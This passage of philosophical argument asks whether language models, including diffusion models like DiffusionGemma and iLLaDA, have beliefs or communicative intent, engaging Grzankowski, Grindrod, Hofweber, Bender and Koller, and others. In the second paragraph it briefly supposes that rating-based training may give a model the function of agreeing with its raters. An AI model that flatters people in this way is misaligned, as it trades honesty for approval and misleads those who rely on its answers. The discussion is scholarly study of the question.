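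Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models to Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and later as a toy, because developers train the models further to answer questions, give advice and satisfy users. This argument doesn't cover a model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token, but their second argument, about explanation, does. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the first knows about pitchers but not about whisking eggs. The explanation has to mention what each model has learned about how words go together.

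Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can turn states that aren't about the world into states that are, because it is a small part of training and GPT-3 was already impressive without it. But a small change can alter what something is for, as when adding colours and moulds turned a wallpaper cleaner into Play-Doh, and the training that makes a model impressive need not be what gives its states their function. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise a better objection. People who rate a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, so the model may acquire the function of agreeing with its raters.

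If post-training matters, it matters more than the choice between diffusion and next-token prediction. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, Qwen2.5 may have a better claim to beliefs than iLLaDA because it underwent reinforcement learning, which is separate from either model's pretraining.

Most of the trouble in this debate comes from the word "just". Calling DiffusionGemma "just a next-token predictor" is literally false when it writes by diffusion, but a critic could call it "just a token restorer" instead, and the arguments about meaning would continue as before. Grzankowski and colleagues also separate this dismissal from the charge of parroting. Parrots copy sounds without predicting words, and a system that predicts words could in principle understand them.

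An argument that applied only to next-token prediction would have to depend on the model writing in order. One such argument could start from Bender and Koller's idea that speakers use words to convey an intent. A next-token model produces its first word before it has worked out the rest of the sentence, so it may seem to have nothing it intends to say. A masked diffusion model, however, could fill in its conclusion first.

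Piantadosi and Hill think large language models probably do some implicit planning as they process a text, but offer little direct evidence. People also speak one word at a time, so producing words in sequence doesn't rule out an intent. Producing them in a different order doesn't establish one either, since a diffusion model usually begins with the words it predicts with the most confidence, which need not include the main point of the text.
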